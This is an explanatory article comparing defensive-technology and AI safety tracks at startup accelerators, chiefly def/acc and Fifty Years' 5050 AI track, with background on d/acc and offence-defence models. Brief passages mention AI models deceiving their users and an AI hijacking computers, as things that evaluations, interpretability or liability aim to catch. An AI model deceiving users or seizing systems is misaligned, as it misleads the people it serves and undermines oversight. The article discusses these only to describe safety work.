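# Defensive-technology and AI safety tracks at general startup accelerators

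## How startup accelerators work and what a safety track adds

A startup accelerator is a fixed-length program that gives young companies money, advice and introductions, usually for a share of ownership. Many accelerators accept companies of every kind, and some specialise in one industry. Since 2024, a few mainstream programs have opened safety tracks, which are streams within a program that has a different main focus. These tracks are for founders who want to protect people from large technological risks, such as pandemics and cyberattacks, or to make AI systems safer. The best known is def/acc (short for "defensive acceleration"), which Matt Clifford ran in 2024 at Entrepreneurs First, the startup investor he co-founded. In autumn 2025, Fifty Years, a venture capital firm that backs companies built on new science and engineering, added an AI track to 5050, its program for would-be founders.

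The people who run these tracks are betting that the methods that produce payment apps and sales software will also produce defensive and safety technology. How likely they are to be right depends partly on those methods.

### From application to demo day

*Accelerating Startups* (Cohen and Hochberg, 2014) traces the accelerator to Y Combinator, which Paul Graham founded in Massachusetts in 2005. It defines an accelerator, in what has become a standard definition, as a fixed-term program in which a group of companies (a cohort, or batch) start and finish together, receive mentoring and teaching, and take part in a public pitch event at the end.

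Admission is competitive, and the top programs accept as few as one applicant in a hundred. Each accepted company receives a small sum of money and often office space for a program lasting about three months. Founders meet mentors (some programs schedule up to 75 in the first month), attend seminars on subjects like negotiating an investor's terms, and often work seven days a week. The program ends with a demo day, when each company pitches to investors for further funding. Results vary widely between programs. In the 2012 rankings that Cohen and Hochberg summarise, an average of 41% of graduates raised $350,000 or more within a year, but the figure ranged from 5% at the weakest program to 78% at the strongest.

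Accelerators push startups to meet customers and investors early, so that they grow or fail sooner. Incubators, which are older, rent office space to young firms for one to five years and shelter them from the market while they grow. The accelerator approach is probably good for most startups, but it is harder on a company whose product guards against a danger that few buyers worry about yet, because the company has about twelve weeks to find someone who will pay.

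Definitions of an accelerator differ on whether it must take a stake in the companies it supports. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Innovation Accelerators* (2014), a report from the US government's small-business agency, includes investment in exchange for a stake in its definition. The Kauffman Foundation's *Accelerators* (2020) treats the stake as variable, with some programs taking none. The difference matters for safety tracks because 5050 has a fixed term, a cohort and mentors but charges no fee and takes no stake, so it would not qualify as an accelerator under the SBA definition.

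### Choosing people before companies

Entrepreneurs First, which calls itself a talent investor, picks individuals who have no company yet, helps them find cofounders, and only then decides whether to invest. In McKinsey's interview *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford said he wanted to increase the supply of founders, whereas incubators, accelerators and venture funds all assume that the company already exists, as though that supply were fixed.

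Entrepreneurs First assesses applicants individually, and even existing cofounders must apply separately. It gives those it admits a grant to cover living costs for twelve weeks while they pair off and try out ideas. It reports that 80% of them find a cofounder within eight weeks, though that figure doesn't show how many of the pairs last. An investment committee then decides which teams to fund. Those it selects enter a second stage much like an ordinary accelerator, with up to $250,000 in funding and another twelve weeks in San Francisco that end in a demo day.

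A conventional venture firm asks about the size of the market, the likely margins and the competition. A talent investor can't, because its applicants haven't chosen a market yet. Clifford told McKinsey that his firm looks instead for "edge", a personal advantage such as deep knowledge of a technology or years inside an industry, on which the person might plausibly build a large company. For the same reason, a talent investor can't ask applicants whether their product will reduce some risk. It can only ask about their skills and motives, and see what they do with them.

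5050 falls between the two models. It accepts scientists and engineers who don't have an idea for a company and lets them continue their doctorate or job while they attend three or four hours of sessions a week. But it promises neither a cofounder nor an investment at the end.

### Shares, SAFEs and the seed round

A few financial terms recur whenever programs describe their offers.

Equity is ownership of a company in the form of shares. Y Combinator, for example, gets 7% of each company for $125,000, according to Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*.

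Dilution occurs when a company issues new shares and existing shareholders' percentages shrink. In an example from Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide*, founders who own 90% of a company hold 81% after investors take 10% of it.

A seed round is the first substantial sum a startup raises from outside investors, usually to build a product and hire people to sell it. If investors put in $500,000 and agree that the company is worth $5 million including their money, they own 10%.

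At this stage founders and investors often sign a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", instead of setting a share price. The investor pays now and gets shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. The main term to negotiate is the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money will convert. A listing for the *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, which backs startups working on AI safety and security, offers $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap. If that cap includes the SAFE money, as it does in Y Combinator's current form, the fund will get at least 1% of the company, before the new investors' shares dilute it.

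A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause lets an early investor adopt any better terms that a company later gives another investor. Y Combinator invests a further $375,000 in each company through a SAFE with an MFN clause and no cap. If the company then sells SAFEs to others at a $15 million cap, Y Combinator's $375,000 also converts at that cap, for a 2.5% stake. That brings its total stake to 9.5%, compared with the 7% that people usually quote. Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, found that 7% was the median stake startups sold for $500,000 that year, but he excluded the second SAFE from the comparison.

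### Investment returns and grants

A program that takes equity typically receives no money from a company until somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. Investors call either event an exit, and exits are uncommon. In the 2012 rankings, an average of 4% of graduates had had an exit worth $1 million or more, although many of the programs were only a few years old. The program therefore relies on a few companies whose returns are so large that, as Clifford told McKinsey, they pay for everything else many times over. This gives it good reason to prefer a company that might become enormous to one that will surely be useful but stay small.

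A program that lives on grants depends instead on the foundation or government behind it renewing its funding. It can support a company with a modest market as long as it can show the funder the results the funder wanted, which are not necessarily about safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, pays for 5050's British cohorts, which include an AI safety track. ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* reports the results of two cohorts as 86 scientists and engineers, 26 companies and more than £7.75 million raised, much the same figures an investor would publish.

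Many programs mix the two kinds of money. 5050 is free, but Fifty Years, the firm behind it, earns its money from venture investments and can invest in the founders it meets there. Fifty Years says it wants to improve participants' chances whether or not it invests in them. That may well be true, and the firm presumably also benefits from meeting promising scientists early. A program's source of funding doesn't show how much it cares about safety.

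### What a safety track can change

Themed accelerators have existed since at least 2014, when Cohen and Hochberg listed programs for energy, education and health companies, and others for women founders or for the users of one corporation's products. A theme like health points founders to an industry with existing buyers, such as hospitals, insurers and drug firms. "Safety" describes an effect on the world, often on people who will never be customers, so the theme gives a founder much less help in working out who will pay.

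A program that opens a safety track can change who gets in, which ideas it encourages, who advises the founders, and who invests afterwards.

A safety track changes the cohort most directly through admissions. Entrepreneurs First usually took only individuals, but Clifford (2024) announced in *Introducing def/acc at EF* that he would consider a very small number of teams that were already building. A track can also reserve places for people with a particular background. Fifty Years aimed its AI track at AI researchers, who might otherwise have stayed at a university or joined a large laboratory.

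Accelerators usually encourage this work by publishing a list. Clifford's list included questions about what governments will need against attackers with much stronger cyber capabilities, and how people can keep a shared sense of reality when the information around them is hostile. Fifty Years named product areas, including tools that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, software that makes a model's decisions easier to inspect, and screening against the misuse of AI in biology. Such lists conflict slightly with talent investing. Clifford was steering founders at least mildly with his def/acc list, though he had told McKinsey that the people his firm picks come up with the ideas, and that the firm "messed up" whenever it tried to predict the future itself.

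Programs advertise their advisers more than anything else they offer. Clifford promised to advise every funded team himself, and listed others who had agreed to take part, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Kate Bingham, who had chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce. 5050's mentors include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Such people know the technical problems, and some of them work for organisations that might buy the products, which could help a young company more than the advice. A name on a web page is weak evidence that a company got either benefit, because it shows only that someone agreed to help, not how many hours they gave or whether a founder changed course as a result.

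A safety track could also change how startups raise money after the program, by bringing in investors who care about safety for its own sake or by setting aside a fund for graduates. Clifford announced neither. He listed three differences from his firm's other programs: his own involvement, the speakers and advisers, and the admission of existing teams. Otherwise the track followed the firm's usual arrangement, with founders working towards a seed round.

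A program may change only one of these things and still call the result a track. For example, it could add a list of suggested ideas to its application page and keep the same partners, mentors and demo day audience. The changes are also unlikely to matter equally. Founders can ignore a list or an adviser, but if the accelerator or seed investors reject them, their company may never exist. A track that changes the speakers but not the later investors affects what founders hear more than which companies survive.

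### Tracks, ordinary admissions and dedicated programs

Safety companies can get into an accelerator without a safety track. Snowflake, a data-software company, runs an accelerator for startups that build business applications of AI. Its spring 2026 cohort included amotivv, which records how companies' AI agents reach their decisions, and Chora, which turns the habits of good salespeople into software. It also included Resemble AI, which sells tools for both detecting and making synthetic audio and video. Snowflake presented them all as selling products that enterprises want, and didn't single any out for reducing risk. Companies like these are a useful comparison because they suggest what the market will support without anyone's encouragement.

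At the other end are dedicated safety accelerators, which admit only safety startups. Seldon Lab, in San Francisco, takes only startups working on AI security or AI assurance, which means testing, monitoring, auditing or certifying AI systems. Seldon Labs, the company that runs it, planned to take five to ten teams for its second batch, from January to April 2026, and said that teams from the first had raised a total of more than $10 million. Seldon Lab is otherwise mostly similar to mainstream accelerators. It operates for profit and was raising money for itself on Y Combinator's SAFE, in addition to a $53,000 grant from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund. It advertised a conversation with Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, for the second batch's demo day.

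A general program with a safety track lies between the two. Its founders get the larger program's reputation, alumni and investors, but also its habits and its need for returns. A dedicated accelerator can turn away companies with no safety purpose, but it has less control over the companies it admits once they finish the program and must find customers. Seldon Labs, which admits only safety companies, said one of the most likely ways its second batch could fail was that some companies would "drift away from safety-critical problems" despite its guidance. Such drift is probably at least as likely in a safety track inside a general investor's portfolio.

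So a program's label is of little help in judging a safety track. Judging one requires finding out which companies it attracts, whether they would have started anyway, and how they fare under commercial selection, the series of choices by programs, investors and customers that decides which companies survive and in what form. It also requires finding out whether anyone is safer as a result, which is presumably what founders and funders care about most, though they have published least on it.

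## What counts as defensive technology

The idea behind def/acc is about twenty years older than the program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential. He wrote that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could end humanity. People have some influence over which technology comes first, so he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to arrive before biological weapons.

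His list of technologies worth speeding up also included surveillance, which could help governments enforce regulation, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which he thought might reduce other dangers despite posing its own. People can agree with the principle and still disagree completely about what to build. Many who now worry about AI, for example, would probably want to slow both of these technologies.

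### Buterin's d/acc and Clifford's def/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, renamed the idea d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The d can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He offered d/acc as an alternative to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress of almost every kind, and the essay was partly a response to it. Buterin shares much of the movement's enthusiasm but doesn't think the pursuit of profit will lead to the right technologies by itself.

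Buterin judges a technology by its effect on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attack and defence. He applies this to physical protection, disease, computer security and "info-defense", meaning tools that help people work out what is true when they may not agree on who the attacker is. He also thinks easy defence makes free societies possible. Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons and voters partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, somebody can offer to protect everyone else and then stay in charge.

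About a year later, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained the name by describing what goes wrong when each part is left out. Decentralizing technology without caring about defence leaves everyone exposed to attack. Building defences without decentralizing them means trusting the authorities, who are often a source of danger themselves (he suggests that government-funded virus research may have caused the Covid pandemic). Pursuing decentralized defence without wanting faster progress means giving up the benefits of growth and falling behind whoever cheats.

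Clifford quoted Buterin's first essay in his announcement of May 2024 and recommended that founders read it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then advertised the program to listeners of its interview with Buterin, as a way to start a business in the technologies Buterin favoured. But Clifford kept only part of Buterin's idea. He uses def/acc to mean building technology that protects people from the biggest threats, including pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. He doesn't require the technology to be decentralized or open to public inspection. He asks what could preserve human agency in a world of powerful AI, which is close to Buterin's concern. But he also asks what governments will need against attackers, and a secret product sold only to an intelligence agency would be a reasonable answer. Buterin would probably object to such a product, because he wants technology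 that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge.

They differ less sharply on military technology. Clifford includes it, writing that def/acc "isn't (just)" about technology for the military, and his leading example is missile defence. Buterin also counts missile defence as defensive, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, and tools for living without long supply chains are of little use to an attacker. He worries more about who will own the weapons. He argues that people can be enthusiastic about military technology in general only if they believe the strongest power will reliably be in the right, now and in the future.

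### Clifford's argument

Clifford argues that progress sometimes creates dangerous capabilities, and that people can either restrict these or build protection against them. He calls protection "close to a free lunch" and says companies can build it. Each of these claims has critics.

Some sceptics accept that technology creates dangers but doubt that the harm grows as technology improves. They point out that advances in biotechnology have brought no noticeable rise in biological attacks. They suggest that this is because the attackers in most conflicts also have something to defend, so a new technology rarely favours one side for long. Buterin thinks that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, as happened with smog, but he replies that the fixes took deliberate effort, such as the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The lack of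 a rise in attacks so far is also weak evidence about a catastrophe that would only have to happen once, and a lone terrorist has much less to defend than a state.

Clifford presents the possible responses as "blunt the spear", meaning bans and regulation, or "strengthen the shield". People who expect superintelligence within a few years object that defences that take decades to build won't be ready in time, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work as well. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay, and he partly accepted it. He proposed making the people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the damage it does. If that proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He thinks both measures are stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five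 years, and society would still have to use the extra time to build defences. Clifford doesn't claim that technology alone will be enough either, but def/acc, unlike Bostrom's proposal, includes no plan for slowing anything down.

The "free lunch" is Clifford's boldest claim and, as a general rule, his weakest. Work on defence can also help attackers. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting software flaws may help criminals find and exploit those flaws. It leaves investors, among others, to judge whether a defensive development is a net benefit. Defences also have to reach the people who need them. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the prediction that heavy investment will eventually favour defenders assumes that companies will spend money on defence.

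Clifford could reply that he wrote "close to" a free lunch, and that he was comparing defensive technology with regulation, which can hold back useful inventions along with dangerous ones. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that in computer security it is worth trying to help defenders even when nobody knows which side is ahead, because the goal is to push the balance further towards defence wherever it stands now. That is a good reason to look for defensive products, but it doesn't help anyone recognise one. The free-lunch claim may well be true of an air filter but not of a program that breaks into computers to test them.

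Companies may find it hard to make money from defences, which often protect people who don't pay for them. A city that catches an outbreak early, for example, also protects its neighbours. Buterin adds that minimising central control makes many ordinary business models difficult, so he wants better ways to fund public goods. He also complains that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, which makes it harder for them to earn public trust. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Several grantees of Balvi, a fund for defence against airborne disease, have built businesses even though it requires their projects to be open source. Liability could also create customers, since a firm that has to pay when an AI hijacks its computers has a reason to secure them. Clifford avoids part of the difficulty by not asking for openness, but his founders still have to build defences that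 somebody will buy, and these may not be the ones people most need.

### How investment changes the balance

A product that people buy and use may help attackers at one time and defenders at another. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to that balance when both sides invest more.

One of their models concerns software flaws. Suppose that a system contains N flaws that nobody has found. Attackers find A of them, defenders find D, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defenders have missed it. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is:

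A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender work equally hard on a system with ten flaws and each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the expected number rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so most of the attacker's discoveries remain usable. At high levels, the defender has found most of the same flaws, so few remain usable.

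Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can break through a thin line by concentrating forces at its gaps, but as both sides' forces grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to fill the whole front. France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

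The model of software flaws assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the model predicts. If programmers introduce flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders may never reach the point where more investment helps them.

The rise and fall also depends on both sides having the better tool. If only defenders have it, and they go from finding five of the ten flaws to nine while attackers still find five, the expected number of usable flaws falls from 2.5 to 0.5. So a startup that can keep its product in defenders' hands helps at any level of investment, while one whose product quickly reaches everybody may help attackers first. For an investor, who will have the tool is probably a more useful question than whether it is defensive.

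Some defences may never catch up. For missiles fired at a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe give the expected number of hits as:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If interceptors work 80% of the time and every surviving missile hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. In principle the defender could surround the ship with a wall of interceptors, but they would probably get in each other's way.

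### Five test cases

Missile defence is harder to classify than Clifford suggests. He wrote that Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages if missile defences were better. Interceptors protect cities, but nuclear powers also rely on deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. A country with good missile defences might expect to survive retaliation, especially if it had destroyed many of its rival's missiles first. The rival, fearing this, may build more missiles or fire early in a crisis.

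Scholars disagree about whether easier attack makes war more likely. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who take no side, note that many think it does, while others think it can sometimes keep the peace. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, worse even than when attack is very easy. In that moderate case they need large arsenals to deter attacks, and the wars that do break out are large. If the model is right, an excellent shield for everyone could be as good as Clifford hopes, but a partial improvement in defence might leave both states worse off. The same interceptor could also have different effects for a small country facing a few rockets and a nuclear power facing a rival's whole arsenal.

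Pandemic detection is the easiest of the five to call defensive. A network that looks for new viruses in sewage offers an attacker very little, and it also helps against natural outbreaks. Detection doesn't depend on having a cure. That is an advantage because, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out, even a very capable AI system for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

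But a warning is useful only if people act on it. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which air filters have already reduced the virus's spread. Portable air testers then help end the epidemic because about 60% of people follow simple rules, such as wearing a mask when the tester detects the virus. In his scenario, cryptography keeps individuals' data private. A system that sent every citizen's test results to a ministry might detect the outbreak just as well, and it would fit Clifford's definition but not Buterin's.

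Software that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. It favours defence if defenders get it first, or get much more use out of it, and if they fix the flaws it finds. Openness may help them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers respond to publicity by fixing them. An army has no such reason to publish a map of its minefields, so Buterin's preference for openness is more convincing for software than for some kinds of physical defence. The benefit to defence also depends on who the customers are. A startup that sold only to well-protected banks would strengthen defences that were already good, while small organisations with old systems faced attackers who might have similar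 tools.

AI evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, have a related problem. A test that catches a model deceiving its users shows the developer what to fix, which improves safety even if it also makes the product easier to sell. A test of how well a model carries out long programming tasks might warn people about a dangerous ability, but a developer could also use it as a training target and reach that ability sooner. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it advanced offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country was behind it. Some evaluations may be neutral in this sense, while others will favour defence or offence, depending on whether the developer uses the results to hold back a dangerous model or to make it more capable.

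The word "defence" is least informative for autonomous weapons, since governments use it for most of what their armed forces buy. A drone that destroys other drones can fairly be called defensive. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that a large enough swarm could eventually protect a target, because drones, unlike interceptor missiles, can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn. But engineers could probably adapt these drones to attack other targets. Buterin also objects that human soldiers and officials have sometimes prevented wars and saved lives during atrocities, and that an army of robots removes this check on a dictator. His objection would apply even to a weapon that a country bought purely for protection.

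When def/acc was new, an online directory for AI safety founders raised a different complaint, that "defensive" technology could include autonomous weapons or software for medical diagnosis. According to the directory, such products generally wouldn't increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, but might not reduce it either. That assessment was perhaps too relaxed about the weapons, given Buterin's worries, but it was right about the breadth of the category. Clifford never said he would admit only companies that reduce existential risk. His list of threats included cybercrime, and he later said the program was for companies that "make a future with powerful AI go well", which could easily cover a good diagnostic tool. A donor or founder who cares mainly about extinction would need to apply a narrower test than he did.

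### What a selector can check

For someone choosing companies for a safety track, the most useful question about a product is probably what an attacker could do with a copy. It also helps to know whether the product works by destroying something, whether anybody has to act before it protects people, and how much data or control its users must hand over. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists broader factors for AI systems, including the range of a system's capabilities, how easily people can adapt it, how widely available it is and the social setting where people use it. The paper leaves turning these factors into measurable indicators to future research, so for now anyone choosing companies has to rely on judgement.

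At Entrepreneurs First, where most applicants have no product yet, these questions would usually have to wait until the firm decides whether to invest.

By then a selector could be fairly confident that a sewage-monitoring company was working on defence. The other four cases would still depend heavily on what happened after the investment. Attackers might get the same flaw-finding tool, or defenders might buy too little of it to get past the point where it helps attackers most. A rival state might respond to a missile shield by building more missiles. Founders have some control over this through their choice of customers, and a selector can ask whom they would refuse to sell to. But founders may find it much harder to stick to their answer once the company is short of money and a customer they ruled out offers a large contract.

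## The programs compared

A theme as broad as def/acc's rules out little, so a safety track's effect depends heavily on practical arrangements, such as who decides on admission, what founders receive and what they give up in return. These arrangements differ greatly between def/acc and 5050's AI track.

### def/acc at Entrepreneurs First

Clifford announced def/acc on 20 May 2024 and planned a launch event in London ten days later with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in Entrepreneurs First. Founders had until 17 July to apply and until 2 September to join, though Clifford filled places on a rolling basis and let people start early if they were ready.

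Entrepreneurs First offered founders working on safety its usual terms. In return for the 12-week stipend, it got an option to invest $125,000 for 8% of the company's shares and another $125,000 through an MFN SAFE. Funded teams could choose between London and San Francisco for the second 12 weeks. In 2026, the firm's FAQ, *Do I need a visa?*, still listed the price as $125,000 for 8%.

Entrepreneurs First's terms of $125,000 for 8% value a company at about $1.56 million. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund's $10 million cap is more than six times as high. Entrepreneurs First usually starts paying people before they have a company, so the two deals aren't directly comparable. But any existing teams that Clifford admitted might have raised money elsewhere at a much higher valuation, so for them the value of def/acc lay mostly in the advice and introductions.

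Entrepreneurs First gave existing teams the investment at the start instead of after 12 weeks, so it had to judge their products on entry. It could watch everyone else work for those 12 weeks before deciding whether to invest.

Some of each company's funding may have come from another investor. In November 2024, Entrepreneurs First told applicants that a partner, Transpose Platform, provided the second $125,000. Clifford doesn't mention a partner in his announcement, but if def/acc followed the firm's usual arrangement, the partner probably had no part in choosing the theme.

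Besides Jack Clark and Kate Bingham, the advisers Clifford named were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND and a former national security official; and Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government. Several knew from experience what worries governments and how governments respond to emergencies. That knowledge would probably be more useful to a company selling pandemic sensors to a health ministry than to one selling software to AI developers.

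Microsoft offered startups in the cohort up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud-computing service. It didn't make clear whether that amount was for each startup or shared among them. If it was for each startup, the credits had a higher face value than the $250,000 investment, but they couldn't be used to pay salaries. Microsoft called the group an "Autumn AI cohort" and presented the credits as a way to train and run AI models, so it seems to have expected mostly AI companies, even though Clifford's theme also included pandemics and nuclear war.

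Clifford described the cohort only as "small", and Microsoft gave no number either.

### Whether def/acc ran again

Clifford and Microsoft describe only one cohort, from autumn 2024. Microsoft invited people to register their interest in "future cohorts" with an Entrepreneurs First employee, so the firm evidently considered repeating the programme. But Clifford's website, which he has updated since joining Anthropic in September 2026, uses the past tense: "In 2024, I ran an EF programme".

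Directories for founders are more confusing. In October 2026, *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a list that members of the online forum LessWrong maintain, still recommended Entrepreneurs First because "they run def/acc". A separate entry called def/acc "a new program", more than two years after its launch. That entry came first among the incubation programs in the September 2025 version, but by October 2026 it had moved to the very end, where the older version had a "Dustbin" for things that no longer existed. An editor may therefore have decided that def/acc was over and forgotten to change the Entrepreneurs First entry. *Founder Toolkit*, a similar directory last updated in March 2026, included def/acc among its incubators without dates.

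Clifford should know much better than volunteers who may be copying old entries. Def/acc most likely ran once, although his sentence doesn't rule out a later cohort run by someone else.

He has less and less time to run another. He stepped down as chief executive in 2023, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, and was chair of the firm when he launched def/acc. By 2026, according to his site, he had become non-executive chair, a role that normally means overseeing a company without managing it. The business analyst de la Maza, in *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role*, puts the commitment at one day a week. In September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The job is full-time, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict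 of interest concerns*, and within days he resigned as chair of ARIA, the British funding agency.

A stream can outlast the person who started it if the firm makes it part of its routine. Entrepreneurs First had most of what it would need to do this, including money, an investment committee and at least one other person handling enquiries. It also still offers specialised programs, and in September 2026 it was inviting interest in XF2, a London program for people with at least seven years' experience who had already co-founded a company. The name suggests that XF2 was the second program of its kind.

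def/acc depended on Clifford more than an ordinary program depends on any one person. He took the applications, chose the theme and promised to advise every funded team, and the advisers had presumably agreed to help because he asked them. A successor could quickly copy the terms, but might need longer to persuade a former head of Google to take part again.

The founders of the 2024 companies still have Entrepreneurs First as a shareholder, but they may see much less of the adviser they signed up for. Clifford's new job could help founders who want to sell to Anthropic, but it could be awkward for those whose products test Anthropic's models or who sell mainly to its competitors.

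Some programs outside general accelerators use Buterin's term, d/acc. LessWrong's 2026 list includes a d/acc residency for 15 builders and a grant program for projects that fit the d/acc philosophy.

### 5050's AI track

Fifty Years added the AI track to 5050, an existing program for scientists and engineers in fields from energy to biotechnology. In autumn 2025 Fifty Years advertised two versions. The American one held sessions in San Francisco, Boston and online, and the British one in London and online. Each began with a kickoff weekend and included a three-day retreat. Fifty Years gives the length as 13 weeks in its main description and 16 in its FAQ, while *Founder Toolkit* gives it as 12 to 14. The advertised dates, from the end of September to December, fit 13 weeks best.

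The Fifty Years program takes three or four hours a week for 13 weeks, which totals 39 to 52 hours, plus the two trips. A def/acc founder could easily spend that long on a company in a single week. The program's hours are enough for a researcher to find out whether starting a company is a good idea, which is one of Fifty Years' promises, but not enough to build much. Fifty Years expects participants to pursue their research or startup idea in the rest of their time.

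The weekly workshops cover subjects such as choosing a cofounder, hiring, raising money and finding customers. Partners at Fifty Years also hold a weekly group session and offer individual meetings. A participant who decides against founding a company owes the firm nothing.

Clifford recruited several people who knew government, while Fifty Years mostly recruited people who had built AI systems or companies. Along with Wojciech Zaremba, Fifty Years profiles Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive and later co-founded the alignment company Softmax; Ross Girshick, a computer-vision researcher; Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious; and Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist. Only the profiles of Zaremba and Shear mention safety work. The invitation to Fifty Years' recruitment event, *Building An Aligned AI Future*, also lists Jaan Tallinn, whose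 investment fund gives its profits to AI safety nonprofits. So a participant could get good advice on the technology or the business from any of these people, but should probably be more selective about whom to ask whether a product would make AI safer.

Steph Avraamides, who leads Fifty Years' work in Britain, told ARIA that the agency's support had let the firm start about five years earlier than it otherwise could have. ARIA says the British AI safety track formed around Safeguarded AI, one of the research areas it already funds. Clifford, who ran def/acc, had chaired ARIA since July 2022, and ARIA helped pay for def/acc's nearest counterpart. The two tracks therefore aren't entirely independent signs of interest in the idea, though this doesn't mean Clifford chose 5050.

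After closing applications for the autumn cohort, Fifty Years announced in *Build an Aligned AI Future* that the next cohort would start in March 2026. It also listed five startup ideas it would "love to back", so it was looking for investments as well as participants. The wider 5050 program has evidently continued, since ARIA has reported on applications for a third British cohort, though without a breakdown by track. A second AI cohort is likely but less certain, because the evidence for it is an announced start date rather than a list of participants.

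The AI track still looks more durable than def/acc. Fifty Years runs 5050 with or without the track, several partners share the teaching, and an AI group can be added or removed without rebuilding the rest of the program. Funding is more likely to be the track's weak point, at least in Britain, where ARIA could spend its budget on something else.

### Programs without a safety track

Y Combinator has asked for one kind of safety-related startup, those working on AI interpretability, without opening a separate track for them. According to the forum post *Y-Combinator wants to fund Mechanistic Interpretability startups*, Y Combinator said that AI models need to be interpretable "in contexts where trust is paramount" and offered to fund people building such models or tools that explain the output of existing ones. Interpretability was one of many interests, appearing twelfth on Y Combinator's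 list of requests.

The post's title suggests more than Y Combinator requested. Mechanistic interpretability is research into which computations inside a model produce its behaviour, and some safety researchers hope to use it to detect deception. Y Combinator asked more generally for "explainable AI". Software that gives a bank a readable reason for every loan its model refuses would meet that request, even if it revealed nothing about whether the model might deceive anyone. Y Combinator justified the request by citing the need for trust and the benefits of AI, and the passage in the post doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

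A founder who responded would go through the usual admissions process and get the usual deal, which compares well with def/acc's for a team that already has a company. If each company later sold SAFEs with a $10 million cap that includes the SAFE money, Y Combinator's $500,000 would convert into 10.75% of the company (7% plus 3.75%), and the $250,000 available through def/acc would convert into 9.25% (8% plus 1.25%). The Y Combinator company would get twice as much money for slightly more of its shares, but it would have to get into Y Combinator first and wouldn't have Clifford's advisers.

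An accelerator can publish a request with almost no effort or expense and remove it later without closing a program. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a request had any effect, because some interpretability companies would have applied anyway, and a founder who changed direction because of the list may never have told anyone.

CrowdStrike, a computer-security company, runs a free accelerator with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the chipmaker Nvidia. It admitted 35 startups from around the world for eight weeks in early 2026, according to ITPro's *Startups get seal of approval from CrowdStrike, AWS, and Nvidia*. The startups were to receive mentoring, funding, and technical and sales help. Five finalists would then pitch at the RSA Conference, a computer-security event in San Francisco, for an award that might bring an investment from CrowdStrike's fund.

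Many of these companies could have applied to def/acc, since Clifford's definition includes defensive cyber capabilities. The cohort covered threat detection, identity security, cloud protection and safe data handling. The program lacks an AI safety mission. Its organisers describe AI as a tool that attackers use and defenders can use in response, not as a technology that might itself behave dangerously.

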